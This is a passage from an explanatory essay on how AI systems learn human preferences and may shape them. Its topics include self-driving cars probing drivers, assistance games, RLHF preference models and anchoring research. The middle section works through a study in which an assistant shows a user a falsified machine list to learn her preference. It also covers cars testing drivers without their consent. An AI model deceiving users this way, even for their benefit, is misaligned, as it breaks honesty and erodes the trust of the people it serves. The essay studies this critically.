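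Finding out whether a driver wants to merge, or how fast she would like to go, comes closer to learning a preference. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) tries to estimate a driver's preferred speed in simulation. The human driver wants to travel at 25 metres per second but is stuck behind a self-driving car doing 20. After 50 seconds, a car that only watches her estimates that she wants to go at 19.86, because it doesn't account for the fact that it is holding her up. A car that alternates five seconds of watching with five of testing estimates 23.56.

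The car then uses its estimate to influence her driving. If her preferred speed seems to be above 23, it finds a gap in the faster lane and slows down to block her until she moves into the gap. Her speed rises by 20%. The watching car would never have done this, since its estimate was too low. Learning a preference and influencing behaviour are separate optimisation problems here, but the second uses the model of the driver learned in the first. The driver ends up closer to the speed she wanted, but a car with a different objective could use the same estimate to slow her down.

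### Crowds, and a planner that does both

*Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering* (Ji, Pan and colleagues, 2025) extends the method from one driver to a crowd of pedestrians. The robot tries to infer three personality traits from how people move. It adds up the expected information gain over everyone it can see, so it tends to approach the people whose traits are most uncertain. In simulation, testing people reduced the average error by 29.2% and the remaining uncertainty by 79.9%, compared with only watching them.

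Testing helped less in a crowd. It halved the error with one person on a ring-shaped path, but reduced the error by only 13% with 100 people. People in a dense crowd are always getting in one another's way, so an observer sees plenty of reactions without causing any.

Ji and colleagues also had 20 people steer a figure through a simulated crowd. The robot labeled each person "aggressive" or "shy", and its labels matched the results of a personality questionnaire 70% of the time. This is a modest result, because calling everyone aggressive would have been right 55% of the time.

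*Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu, 2026) combines testing and steering in a single objective. One term rewards the car for reducing its uncertainty about the other driver, and a second penalises departures from preset patterns of safe, cooperative driving. To limit risk, the planner also simulates 100 ways the encounter could go and requires the average cost of the worst five to stay below a fixed threshold.

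In 500 simulated runs of each scenario, the planner completed 96% of lane merges and 94% of crossings, compared with 82% and 78% for Wang and colleagues' method. It merged in 2.0 seconds on average, while the three comparison methods took 4.7 to 6.8 seconds. It also left smaller gaps, averaging 7.6 metres in merges, compared with 8.1 to 9.8 metres for the other methods. Some of its failures were crashes, typically in dense, fast traffic. The other drivers were all simulated and reacted predictably to being tested.

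At a crossing with no right of way, the car edged forward, which both tested the other driver and signalled that it planned to go first, so she yielded. (The signal would mislead her if the car did not plan to go.) The car then inferred with high confidence that she was cooperative. But she might have gone first if it had waited, so the inference may reflect the effect of the test more than her disposition.

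An objective that rewards certainty can encourage steering. Suppose the horn in the earlier example startles distracted drivers into paying attention, so that 95% of drivers are now attentive. A car that knows this can lower the entropy of its belief about a driver from 1 bit to 0.29 just by sounding the horn, without learning whether that driver had been on the phone. Sadigh and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the driver's type stays fixed. They acknowledge that this assumption may be false, and that a defensive driver might become more aggressive when a car tests her.

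### What the test costs the driver

A nudge is most dangerous for a distracted driver, who is least likely to react. In the two-type example, 45% of all nudges are directed at a distracted driver who doesn't brake, and the car must then get out of her way. In the user study, the car did this as the evidence of distraction grew, by returning to its own lane, braking less sharply in front of her or backing away from the crossing.

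The car can do this because the driving reward stays in the objective during a test. But that reward is only one term in a sum, so a large enough information gain can outweigh it. Sadigh reports that in some experiments even the ordinary driving reward balanced safety and progress poorly, and that the car came dangerously close to the human's car or hit it. A hard limit on risk, like the one Chakravarty and colleagues used, protects better, provided the simulated worst cases resemble the real ones. Even then, the designers choose how much risk is acceptable, and the other driver bears part of that risk.

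Tests also waste people's time. An attentive driver who brakes in response to a nudge loses a little speed so that another car can learn something. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Anca Dragan Teaches Automated Vehicles a Lesson in Manners* describes "courteous" cars, whose objective includes a penalty for any extra inconvenience they cause another driver. These cars leave more space when they merge in front of someone. The same penalty could apply to tests, although the car would need some idea of what inconveniences the driver before testing her.

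The car also tests drivers without asking their permission. Human drivers don't ask one another either, but they don't usually record the results. Sadigh and colleagues did not study whether people would accept being tested. The participants in the crowd study signed consent forms, but the researchers didn't tell them that a robot might be present. Afterwards, 80% said that no other figure in the game had behaved unacceptably. The researchers had made the robot less assertive than in the simulations, so this result is weak evidence of how people would react to the full version.

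Consent matters more when the results stay useful for longer. An observation that someone is looking at her phone is out of date within minutes, but an estimate of her personality stays useful well after that. Ji and colleagues hope eventually to use their method to help diagnose autism. To protect privacy, they suggest keeping only the proportions of each personality type in the crowd and discarding the estimates for individuals.

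### Behaviour that the car helps to produce

Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, argues that a car that interacts with people partly causes the behaviour it observes. Feng's argument is about the person inside the car, who may be watching a film while it drives and may have to take over at short notice. As the car approaches roadworks, it asks her to look ahead. She glances up and says she is ready. Her glance may mean that she has understood the situation, or only that she did what the car asked.

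Feng distinguishes revealed behaviour, which shows a state the person was already in, from induced behaviour, which the car's own prompt caused. An eye-tracking camera records the same glance in both cases, so a model that learned to predict readiness from unprompted glances may fail once the car starts prompting them. The same problem arises when a car nudges towards another driver and she looks up.

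Induced behaviour can be useful. If the question prepares the driver to take over, it has served its purpose, even if the car has learned nothing about how attentive she was before. The car needs to know whether she can now steer through the roadworks, and her saying so is weak evidence. Feng recommends experiments that vary the prompts at random and measure how well people then understand the road and control the car. Researchers should also record the times when the car stayed silent. Otherwise prompts may look effective only because the car gave them in easy situations or to responsive drivers.

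Questions have a drawback here as well, because a driver who is working out which lane the car is asking about has less attention for the roadworks and less time to take the wheel.

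## An assistant that shows a false choice to learn a preference

A machine should ask a person a question only if the answer is worth more than the time it takes her to respond. For the testing car, a programmer had to set the value of information by choosing λ. In an assistance game, nobody has to choose this number because the machine and the person share one reward, so information is worth exactly as much as it improves what the machine does for her.

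### A reward that only the human knows

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined the assistance game, in which a human and a robot act in the same world and both receive the reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). Here s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the human's and the robot's actions, and θ stands for the human's values. The human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it watches her. Neither player gets a bonus for teaching or learning, but both usually benefit from it because a robot that knows θ can earn more reward for them both.

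In one example, the human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot watches and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she considers only her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that assumes she chose this way concludes only that θ is below 0.5, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. But if she makes one of each, worth 1, the robot concludes that she has little preference between them and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best pair of strategies, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55).

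For years researchers could solve only tiny games of this kind. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft, where the player's goal could be any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. If the assistant builds the walls too tall and the player breaks one block, it works out the right height and removes the other blocks above it. The assistant cut the number of blocks a simulated player had to place or break from 200 to 158, and real players also needed significantly fewer actions.

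Laidlaw and colleagues write that assistance games remove incentives for deception, because the assistant's reward depends on what the person wants rather than on her feedback. This is a good argument against flattery, since the assistant gains nothing from her praise for bad work. But it doesn't rule out misleading her for her own benefit.

### Two CPU machines, one in disguise

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that the human and the assistant both see the whole state of the world. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) let each see only part of it, and let the assistant affect what the human sees. An action interferes with the human's observations if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but given her more information.

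In the paper's example, a user must choose between two machines to run a computing job. She cares a lot about whether a machine specialises in graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and a little about whether a CPU comes from Intel or AMD. The assistant knows neither preference. Both of today's machines are CPU machines, one of each brand, so her choice from an honest list would reveal only which brand she prefers. But the assistant will later have to choose between a GPU machine and a CPU machine for her. To learn which type she prefers, it alters the list so that one of today's machines appears to be a GPU machine, and watches which one she picks.

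Like Amin and Singh's learner, the assistant needs to see her choose from a different set of options. It can't add a real GPU machine, so it changes what she believes her options are instead, as the painted wall did for the mouse in the maze.

Emmons and colleagues assign a value of 10 to getting the right type of machine later and 1 to getting the preferred brand today. For illustration, suppose also that the assistant initially assigns equal probability to her preferring either type, and that an honest question lowers her payoff by c because it takes time and effort.

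| What the assistant does | Today | Later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the true list, then guesses | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Shows the false choice | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Shows the true list and asks | 1 − c | 10 | 11 − c |

The altered list hides the brands, so she gets her favourite only half the time and the false choice yields 0.5 today. Asking is better than the false choice when c is below 0.5.

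The value of the later job doesn't affect this threshold, because asking her and tricking her both secure the 10. Even if the later job were worth 1,000, the assistant would ask honestly only if she lost less than 0.5 from the question. The threshold depends on how much she loses today from the trick. If she valued the brand at only 0.1, she would have to lose less than 0.05 from the question. An assistant that shares her goals looks for the way to learn that does her the least harm, and a lie about something she hardly cares about does her very little.

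The trick is still worthwhile when the assistant is fairly confident. If it is 90% sure that she prefers GPUs, guessing yields 1 + 9 = 10, which is less than the 10.5 from the trick. Guessing is better only when the assistant is more than 95% sure.

Whether this counts as manipulation depends on the definition. The user ends up 4.5 better off than if the assistant had guessed, so a definition that requires harm would exclude it. A definition based on covertness would include it, because she doesn't know what she is choosing between.

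Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception", because a person who knows the assistant's strategy can still form accurate probabilities about the world. The trick can work even on someone who knows about it. Suppose the user knows that half of the GPU machines on her lists are fake. If she wants a GPU, she should still pick the machine labeled as having one, since it might be real and she loses nothing if it isn't. The assistant learns her preference either way. But if she knew all of them were fake, the label would give her no reason to choose either machine, and the assistant would learn nothing from her choice.

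### Acting naively

The incentive for the false choice depends on how the user chooses. In the paper's definition, a person acts naively if she picks whatever gives her the most immediate reward whenever her choice doesn't affect the later state of the world, even if another choice would have told the assistant something useful. A user who sees two CPU machines and simply takes her favourite brand acts naively, but the paperclip maker doesn't when she gives up 0.02 to teach the robot.

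A less naive user could make the false choice unnecessary by ignoring the brands and taking the first machine if she prefers GPUs and the second if she prefers CPUs. This also yields 10.5, because she gets her favourite brand half the time. But she and the assistant would have to agree on this code beforehand, which Emmons and colleagues consider implausible.

They prove that in some games, every optimal pair of strategies requires either a human who doesn't act naively or an assistant that interferes with her observations. This is true even if the assistant knows nothing that she doesn't and can send her any message, because the missing channel is the one from her to the assistant. They also prove that if both can send each other unlimited messages at no cost, there is always an optimal pair of strategies in which she acts naively, taking what she sees at face value, and the assistant doesn't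 interfere. In the illustration, c is then 0 and honesty yields the full 11.

Sometimes a code needs no prior agreement. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), a human and a robot take turns adding blocks to a half-built shape. Shape A needs two more blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the robot is initially 20% confident that the human wants A, and she puts a block at the side. She would have to do this if she wanted A, but if she wanted B she could equally well start on top. A robot that reads her move literally therefore raises the probability of A only to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or a third, and builds B. If she wants A, she has no move that can prevent this.

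A more sophisticated robot assumes that she chose her move to be understood. If she had wanted B, she would have started on top, which fits only B, so a block at the side must mean A. The signal costs her nothing, because both opening moves are equally good for B. (In the example with the two machines, a code costs her half a point on average.)

But this robot can make mistakes if the person is naive. A naive person who wants B starts at the side half the time, and the robot then builds A. With these probabilities, it would build the wrong shape for naive people 40% of the time, compared with 20% for the literal robot.

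Where no code is obvious, the two players must learn one by trial and error. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give efficient methods that eventually achieve at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the reward from the best pair of strategies. They also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. The human has to follow one of these methods too, which is a lot to ask, so talking is usually easier.

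### What a question costs

Emmons and colleagues point out, however, that real communication takes the human time and effort, and that the two sides will sometimes misunderstand each other. They therefore expect interference to matter in practice even when an assistant can send text messages.

Misunderstandings can matter more than time. If the assistant misreads her answer 5% of the time, asking yields 1 + 9.5 − c = 10.5 − c, which is worse than the false choice however small c is. But this assumes that the assistant always reads the false choice correctly. She might pick the supposed GPU machine because today's job needs one, even though she would want a CPU machine for the later job. The assistant can mention the later job in a question, but not in a false choice about today's job.

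Emmons and colleagues also argue that asking before every decision would be cumbersome for an assistant that makes many of them. This argument seems weaker, because one answer about GPUs can guide every later job, just as one false choice can. An assistant with 20 separate preferences to learn needs 20 questions or 20 tricks, so the comparison between asking and tricking is the same for each preference as before.

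Better questions can make preferences easier to learn. People can attend to only so much when they teach a robot, so their teaching leaves some aspects of a task unclear. The robot in *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) asks about those aspects and explains what to pay attention to. In a user study, the targeted questions and the explanations each significantly improved how well the robot recovered people's rewards, and each made the other more effective. The explanations also influence what information people have, but they do so honestly.

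An assistant can also ask less often. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) treats conversation as an assistance game with a penalty for asking questions. The assistant considers the possible answers, estimates how much each would improve what it does next, and asks only if the expected improvement exceeds the penalty. In the example with the two machines, an answer raises the expected value of the later job from 5 to 10, so the assistant would ask whenever the penalty c was below 5. The method compares asking only with acting, so showing a false list is not an option.

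The assistant was tested on household tasks, such as making an omelette for someone with unknown tastes. It satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. It also did better than an assistant that always asked. The users were simulated, and real people may give vaguer answers.

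When users could correct a wrong answer afterwards, the assistant asked fewer questions, because a correction would give it the same information. This suggests another honest alternative to the false choice, which is to guess the type of machine and let the user object. Suppose an objection reduces the total by k and comes early enough to undo the mistake. She would object half the time, so the total would average 11 − k/2, which is better than the false choice when k is below 1.

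### Other reasons to hide things

Emmons and colleagues identify two further incentives to interfere. One is to convey private information. Suppose a user is choosing from a list of software versions, and only the assistant knows which work with her other programs. If it can't tell her, it can help by hiding the ones that don't. The other comes from human error. A short summary showing which of two commands is better, but not by how much, can lead to better choices than a full manual. In their example, a person who sometimes makes mistakes earns 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual.

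They also simulated a game with five products, each with one quality that only the human sees and another that only the assistant may see. The assistant can communicate only by hiding products. When it had no private information, hiding any product made the outcome worse. The more private information it had, the more products were worth hiding, until hiding more would waste too much of what the human knew. They did not run an experiment on false choices that reveal preferences, so the evidence for that incentive is a proof and a worked example.

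All these games fix the human's values in advance, so the assistant can't gain by changing them, though some agents in assistance games do have an incentive to manipulate what people ask for. The false choice therefore shows that an assistant can share someone's goals and still be dishonest with her, but it doesn't show that learning her values requires dishonesty.

### The price of honesty

Suppose a rule forbids the assistant to falsify the list. The assistant then asks whenever c is below 5, and otherwise guesses. If c is below 0.5, the user loses nothing under the rule, because the assistant would have asked anyway. If c is 1, she gets 10 instead of 10.5. She loses at most 4.5, which happens when c is 5 or more. A question might be that burdensome if she is busy with an emergency, or if she can't put her preference into words but would know it when she saw the machines.

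These figures also make the false choice look better than it is, because the model includes no penalty for misleading her. If a trick harms her by a further d, through wasted effort or lost trust, asking is better whenever c is below 0.5 + d.

Economists face the same problems when they use false choices in research. To study discrimination, they send employers fake résumés that differ only in, say, the applicant's name, and count how many get a call back. One review counted 90 such studies between 2005 and 2016. Kessler, Low and Sullivan (2019), in *Incentivized Resume Rating*, object that employers waste time pursuing candidates who don't exist. Employers may also grow suspicious of real applicants whose résumés look similar.

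Kessler and colleagues instead asked employers to rate 40 résumés that the employers knew were hypothetical, and used the ratings to pick ten real students for them to consider. This gave employers a reason to answer truthfully. The ratings also revealed more than callbacks to fake résumés could, because employers rated their interest in each candidate separately from the chance that the candidate would accept a job, whereas a callback depends on both.

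The assistant could do the same by adding a GPU machine to the list, labelling it hypothetical and asking which machine the user would pick. She would have a reason to answer truthfully, because the assistant will use her answer to choose her next machine. This would work even if she finds her preference hard to describe, and she could still run today's job on the brand she likes.

Open hypotheticals also have limits. Rating the résumés took about half an hour, and Kessler and colleagues couldn't be sure that employers read them as carefully as real ones. An attempt to repeat the study at another university went badly because the researchers had underestimated how much the employers cared about what candidates had studied. The employers rejected many of the hypothetical candidates at once for having studied the wrong subjects.

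## Survey and training questions that shape their own answers

The wording of a question can affect people's answers, since they often work out what they want only after being asked. Asking still seems gentler than moving their walls or nudging towards their lane. Emmons and colleagues proved that an assistant need not mislead anyone if the two sides can communicate freely, but the human in their model already knows what she values.

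### The bet people choose and the bet they price higher

Some of the best-known evidence comes from a Las Vegas casino, where the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets. Slovic describes the study in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). In one pair, the safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both were worth 9 chips on average, and about half the participants chose each. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 88% asked more for the long shot, including 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet.

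Someone who answers like this can lose money without playing either bet. Suppose she values the long shot at 12 chips and the safer bet at 8, but prefers the safer bet when choosing between them. A trader can sell her the long shot for 12 chips, swap it for the safer bet, and buy that back for 8, leaving her with neither bet and 4 fewer chips.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding. They listed thirteen possible flaws, including that the experimenters were psychologists, but the reversals persisted under all their controls. Other researchers eventually eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

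The reversals seem to happen mainly because the two questions draw attention to different things. People who set a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it far enough for the odds, while people who choose focus more on the odds. When the prizes were things like cinema passes instead of money, reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

The same thing happens with public policy. In one study, 67% of people chose a road-safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other groups saw the same two programmes with one figure missing, and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally good. Judging by their answers, only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. An official who favours either programme could therefore get public support for it by choosing which question to ask, without saying anything false.

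Slovic concludes that people often construct their preferences while answering. He quotes a joke about three baseball umpires. The first says he calls pitches as he sees them, the second says he calls them as they are, and the third says they aren't anything until he calls them. Slovic thinks the research best fits the third umpire's view, at least for complex or unfamiliar choices.

### Prices from a social security number

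Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students six products and asked whether they would buy each one at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing they might really have to buy something. The fifth of the class with the highest numbers offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while the fifth with the lowest offered $16, an effect called anchoring. Yet over 95% of the students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball, so they knew which they preferred even though they didn't know how much either was worth to them.

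In another experiment, 132 people listened to an unpleasant noise for 30 seconds. The researchers then asked some of them whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and asked the others the same question with 50 cents. Over nine further rounds, the first group demanded 40 cents on average and the second 60, and the gap did not close with experience. Both groups asked for more money when the noise was longer, so a learner that checked only whether each person's answers were consistent would have found nothing wrong.

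Ariely and colleagues think people treat their first answer as a precedent and keep later answers consistent with it. When they gave people three different anchors in a row, the first anchor affected the final price more than the last one did. This complicates active learning, which uses early answers to choose later questions.

Researchers dispute the size of the effect. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012) tested it again in a laboratory and, according to passages Collins quotes in *Replicating anchoring effects*, found that anchors had very weak effects on the prices of goods and none on the prices of lotteries. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, argue that another reported failure to replicate was consistent with the original. A meta-analysis of 53 studies, which Maniadis co-wrote, found a moderate effect,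 smaller than the early studies had reported. Anchoring is probably real, but an arbitrary number is unlikely to triple what most people will pay.

### Teaching people to answer as the algorithm expects

Companies train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two responses and pick the better one. An algorithm fits a reward function to their picks, and the chatbot learns to produce responses that score highly. Such training can teach a chatbot to win approval it doesn't deserve. The reward function can also be wrong even if every pick is sincere, because the algorithm must assume some rule, called a preference model, by which people turn their values into picks.

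Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people fit a preference model, whereas researchers usually look for a model that fits people better. They taught participants a game in which a delivery vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 per coin and 50 for reaching its goal. Participants then compared pairs of short paths.

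Suppose two paths start six moves from the goal and last three moves each. On the first, the vehicle collects two coins and ends seven moves from the goal. On the second, it heads straight for the goal and ends three moves away.

Under the most common preference model, partial return, people add up the points within each path. The first path scores −1 and the second −3, so the first is better. Under the regret model, people judge a path by how many points the vehicle's decisions lose compared with perfect play. Perfect play from the start earns 50 − 6 = 44. After the first path, the vehicle can finish with at most −1 + 50 − 7 = 42, so that path's regret is 2. After the second, it can still finish with 44, so the regret is 0 and the second path is better.

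Both models turn these scores into probabilities with the exponential model of choice from the tea example (with β = 1, and regret counting as a negative score). Partial return predicts that people will pick the first path 88% of the time, and regret predicts 12%. If a participant looks ahead and picks the second path, an algorithm that assumes partial return may wrongly conclude that she dislikes coins.

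A third model, change in expected return, is based on the position where the vehicle ends up. It differs from regret only when chance is involved. For example, a driver may make a good decision by entering a tunnel with a random exit, but still come out somewhere terrible.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three interventions. The first displayed each path's partial return or regret next to it, without telling participants to use the number. This shows only that influence is possible, because calculating the number requires already knowing the reward function. The second taught participants to calculate one of the two quantities and base their choices on it. The third changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

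| Intervention | Model it aimed at | People (treated / control) | Did answers move towards the model? | Did the algorithm learn a better reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching the rule | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | No, a worse one |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching it, then switching games | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
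| | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| Changing the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Slightly | Yes |
| | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Yes |
| Changing the question, with random tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | Not significantly | Yes |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | Not significantly | Mixed |

There is good evidence that displaying the number works, fairly good evidence that teaching does, and weak evidence that rewording does. Most groups had only nine or ten people, and the statistical tests compared individual answers, so one unusual participant could count about 50 times. The last column is based on the researchers' reading of graphs.

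Teaching people partial return made their answers fit the model better but led to a worse reward function. The researchers attribute this to an identifiability problem, in which answers that follow the rule closely may still not reveal the reward. In the game with tunnels, they hoped that asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" would move people towards the third model, but it significantly moved them towards regret instead. A designer can evidently change people's answers with a few words without knowing which way they will change.

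### Did only the answers change?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wanted to change how people expressed their values, not the values themselves. Their experiments plausibly did this, because they had invented the points and taught them to everyone beforehand, and learning to count coins doesn't make a participant fonder of coins. Outside a game, there is no official list of points to compare with the answers. A changed answer could then mean that the person's values changed or only that they expressed them differently, as with the guest's cup of coffee after the host had praised it.

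Researchers can look for the value in some other place that the intervention didn't touch. Ariely and colleagues did this with 90 students, using three digits of the social security number as the anchor. Students with high numbers demanded $5.76 on average to hear a noise again, and the others $3.55. All of them then ranked the noise against ten other nuisances, such as missing a bus by a few seconds or dropping an ice cream. The anchor had no detectable effect on the ranking, so it had apparently changed the price of the noise without changing how much people disliked it. (A ranking is a coarse measure, though, and could miss a small change.)

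Repeating the neutral question some weeks later would also help. If the answers return to what they were, the values probably never changed.

The preference models also offer a way to check whether the questions change what people value. One group could answer the question about immediate outcomes and another the question about decision-making, and the algorithm could fit a reward function to each set of answers with the matching model. If neither question affects people's values, the two reward functions should agree, though they could also agree if both questions had changed people's values in the same way. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose collecting both kinds of answer for a different reason, that each contains information the other lacks. Partial return shows that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and regret shows that buying the ticket was a mistake.

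A question's influence over its answers is fairly harmless if the algorithm treats each answer as a reply to the question people saw. It becomes manipulative when someone passes the answers off as replies to a different question. For example, a company could ask raters which medical advice is more reassuring, train a chatbot on the results, and announce that the chatbot gives the advice people prefer.

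### Ratings with no opinion behind them

Sometimes people have no opinion to express. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, mention someone who rated a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" three times and gave it scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

They searched two RLHF datasets for pairs of ratings that one person had given to the same or very similar material, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. They found that 20% of pairs were inconsistent in PRISM, which contains ratings of chatbot responses, and 36% in PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is.

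The researchers then sorted 44 PRISM cases in which someone had rated identical material inconsistently. In 25, they judged that there was nothing to have an opinion about. In another 14, people seemed to have constructed a preference each time. One person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 points and later at 54, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and then evasive. Four cases looked like confusion about the task, and only one looked like a real but unsettled view. These proportions depend on the researchers' judgement and don't cover consistent ratings.

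In PluriHarms, inconsistent raters also affected the overall results. The less consistent half rated requests 13 points less harmful on average than the other half, and leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Part of this may be arithmetic, since someone who rates everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering raters would produce a better chatbot. But whoever decides which raters to drop can change the measured opinion of what is harmful without influencing anyone's views.

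Changed answers can also be meaningful. Keswani's earlier work simulated people whose moral preferences shifted, while *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2026) followed 404 real people through three to five sessions over up to two weeks. In each session, participants made 60 decisions about which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. On average, people changed their answer to the same pair 6% to 20% of the time, more often when the pair involved many trade-offs.

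When the researchers trained a separate model on each person's choices, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and apparent decision rules were both unstable than for people who were stable in both respects. The error rate also tended to rise as the training data got older. A version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers had a smaller gap of 5 points but was less accurate for every group.

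Many of the more stable participants based their decisions on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. If they were getting tired, an AI should follow their early answers, but if they had worked out what mattered to them, it should follow the later ones. Their choices alone don't show which happened, so Keswani and colleagues recommend also asking people for their reasons.

### Finding out what you like

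A person's answers can change even when the value behind them is stable. In *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026), Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin study a consumer whose tastes never change but who doesn't know what they are. She tries things, compares how much she enjoyed them with what she expected, and updates her estimates. A provider decides what she tries and in what combinations.

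Suppose she expects 8 units of enjoyment from an opera and 4 from a dinner out, but each is really worth 6 to her. An evening with both gives her the 12 she expected, so on average she learns nothing. A provider that sells only the combination can let her go on overrating opera indefinitely. If it makes the dinner 50% larger, she expects 14 and gets 15. She may credit some of the extra enjoyment to the opera, which would push her estimate of it even further above 6.

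She would learn fastest by trying each thing separately and equally often. The provider therefore needs the same influence over her options whether it wants to help her discover her tastes or prevent her from discovering them. The opera trick also requires knowing both her tastes and her mistakes. But Della Lena and colleagues show that a provider can slow her learning without knowing either, by repeating the combinations she has already had most often. Breaking up those combinations speeds up her learning.

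An AI system can also help by explaining things. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, point out that a new hiker can't say how deep she wants the lugs on her boots if she has never heard of lugs. They asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater. Nobody could answer every question without help. People stated a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation. But the study counted any answer that wasn't blank as a success, so it can't distinguish preferences that the examples revealed from those they suggested.

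The researchers also tested five language models, all since superseded, as shopping agents for simulated users. Each user had an item in mind but could describe some of its features only after a suitable example or explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it had a full description, and 27.6% after a conversation of up to five turns. No model exceeded 56% for clothes, films or books. The models asked many questions but typically explained nothing. *AcCoRD* (2026) similarly tests agents on users who prefer unusual options they would be unlikely to think of themselves.

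In Saracay and colleagues' benchmark, the right item is fixed before the conversation starts, so the agent can fail to help the user find it but can't persuade her to want a different one. This makes the agents easy to score, but it leaves out the main danger of letting a shop help people decide what they want.

### Is there anything to identify?

If a preference doesn't exist until someone asks about it, no data can reveal what it was beforehand. Two shop assistants might show the same customer different sweaters, and she might sincerely end up wanting a V-neck with one and a polo neck with the other. Neither assistant has misread her, and we can't say that one helped her while the other shaped her unless we object to one assistant's methods.

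Doctors face a more serious version of this problem. Slovic discusses the philosopher MacLean, who argues that if patients construct their preferences while a doctor explains the options, the doctor can't just supply information and leave the choice to them. MacLean says the doctor should help consciously and without dominating the patient, but gives no simple rules for doing so. Deliberately shaping preferences isn't always wrong. *Constructive Alignment* notes that public health campaigns treat the desire to smoke as a legitimate target because addiction and misinformation helped create it.

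However, the third umpire's view doesn't hold for all preferences. Participants in the kidney study gave the same answer to a repeated pair at least 80% of the time on average. In PluriHarms, 71% of the ratings of equivalent requests were within 15 points of each other. Some people also have preferences they can't put into words. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, found that as few as two of a person's choices predicted their preferences as well as instructions they had written for an AI. People often misjudged which method worked better.

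A learner can also measure how much a person's answers vary, just as it can infer how strongly a guest prefers tea from how often she takes it. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on weak preferences can be reasonable. Ariely and colleagues suggest that a shopper has a range of acceptable prices for a bottle of wine, say from $5 to $30, and that anchors matter when they fall inside it. A learner could identify that range without pressing her for an exact price, which its questions would partly create.

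Experiments can roughly test whether help reveals preferences or creates them. Researchers could randomly vary which examples people see first and check whether they still end up wanting the same things. By this standard, the students did prefer the keyboard to the trackball, but the price they put on the keyboard depended partly on their social security numbers. The test works only if someone varies the help at random, and a shop that earns more from V-necks has little reason to do that.

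## Recommender systems that can predict tastes or steer them

A shop that puts its V-necks by the door will sell more of them, and a manager who predicted good sales will look clever. Recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts, videos or products each user sees, can fulfil their own predictions in the same way. A platform that expects a user to like a video shows it near the top of her feed, where she is more likely to click on it. The platform can therefore predict people better either by learning what they like or by making them more predictable. (A recommender can't argue with anyone, as a chatbot can, so its influence comes from what it shows.)

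### How far a platform can move its users

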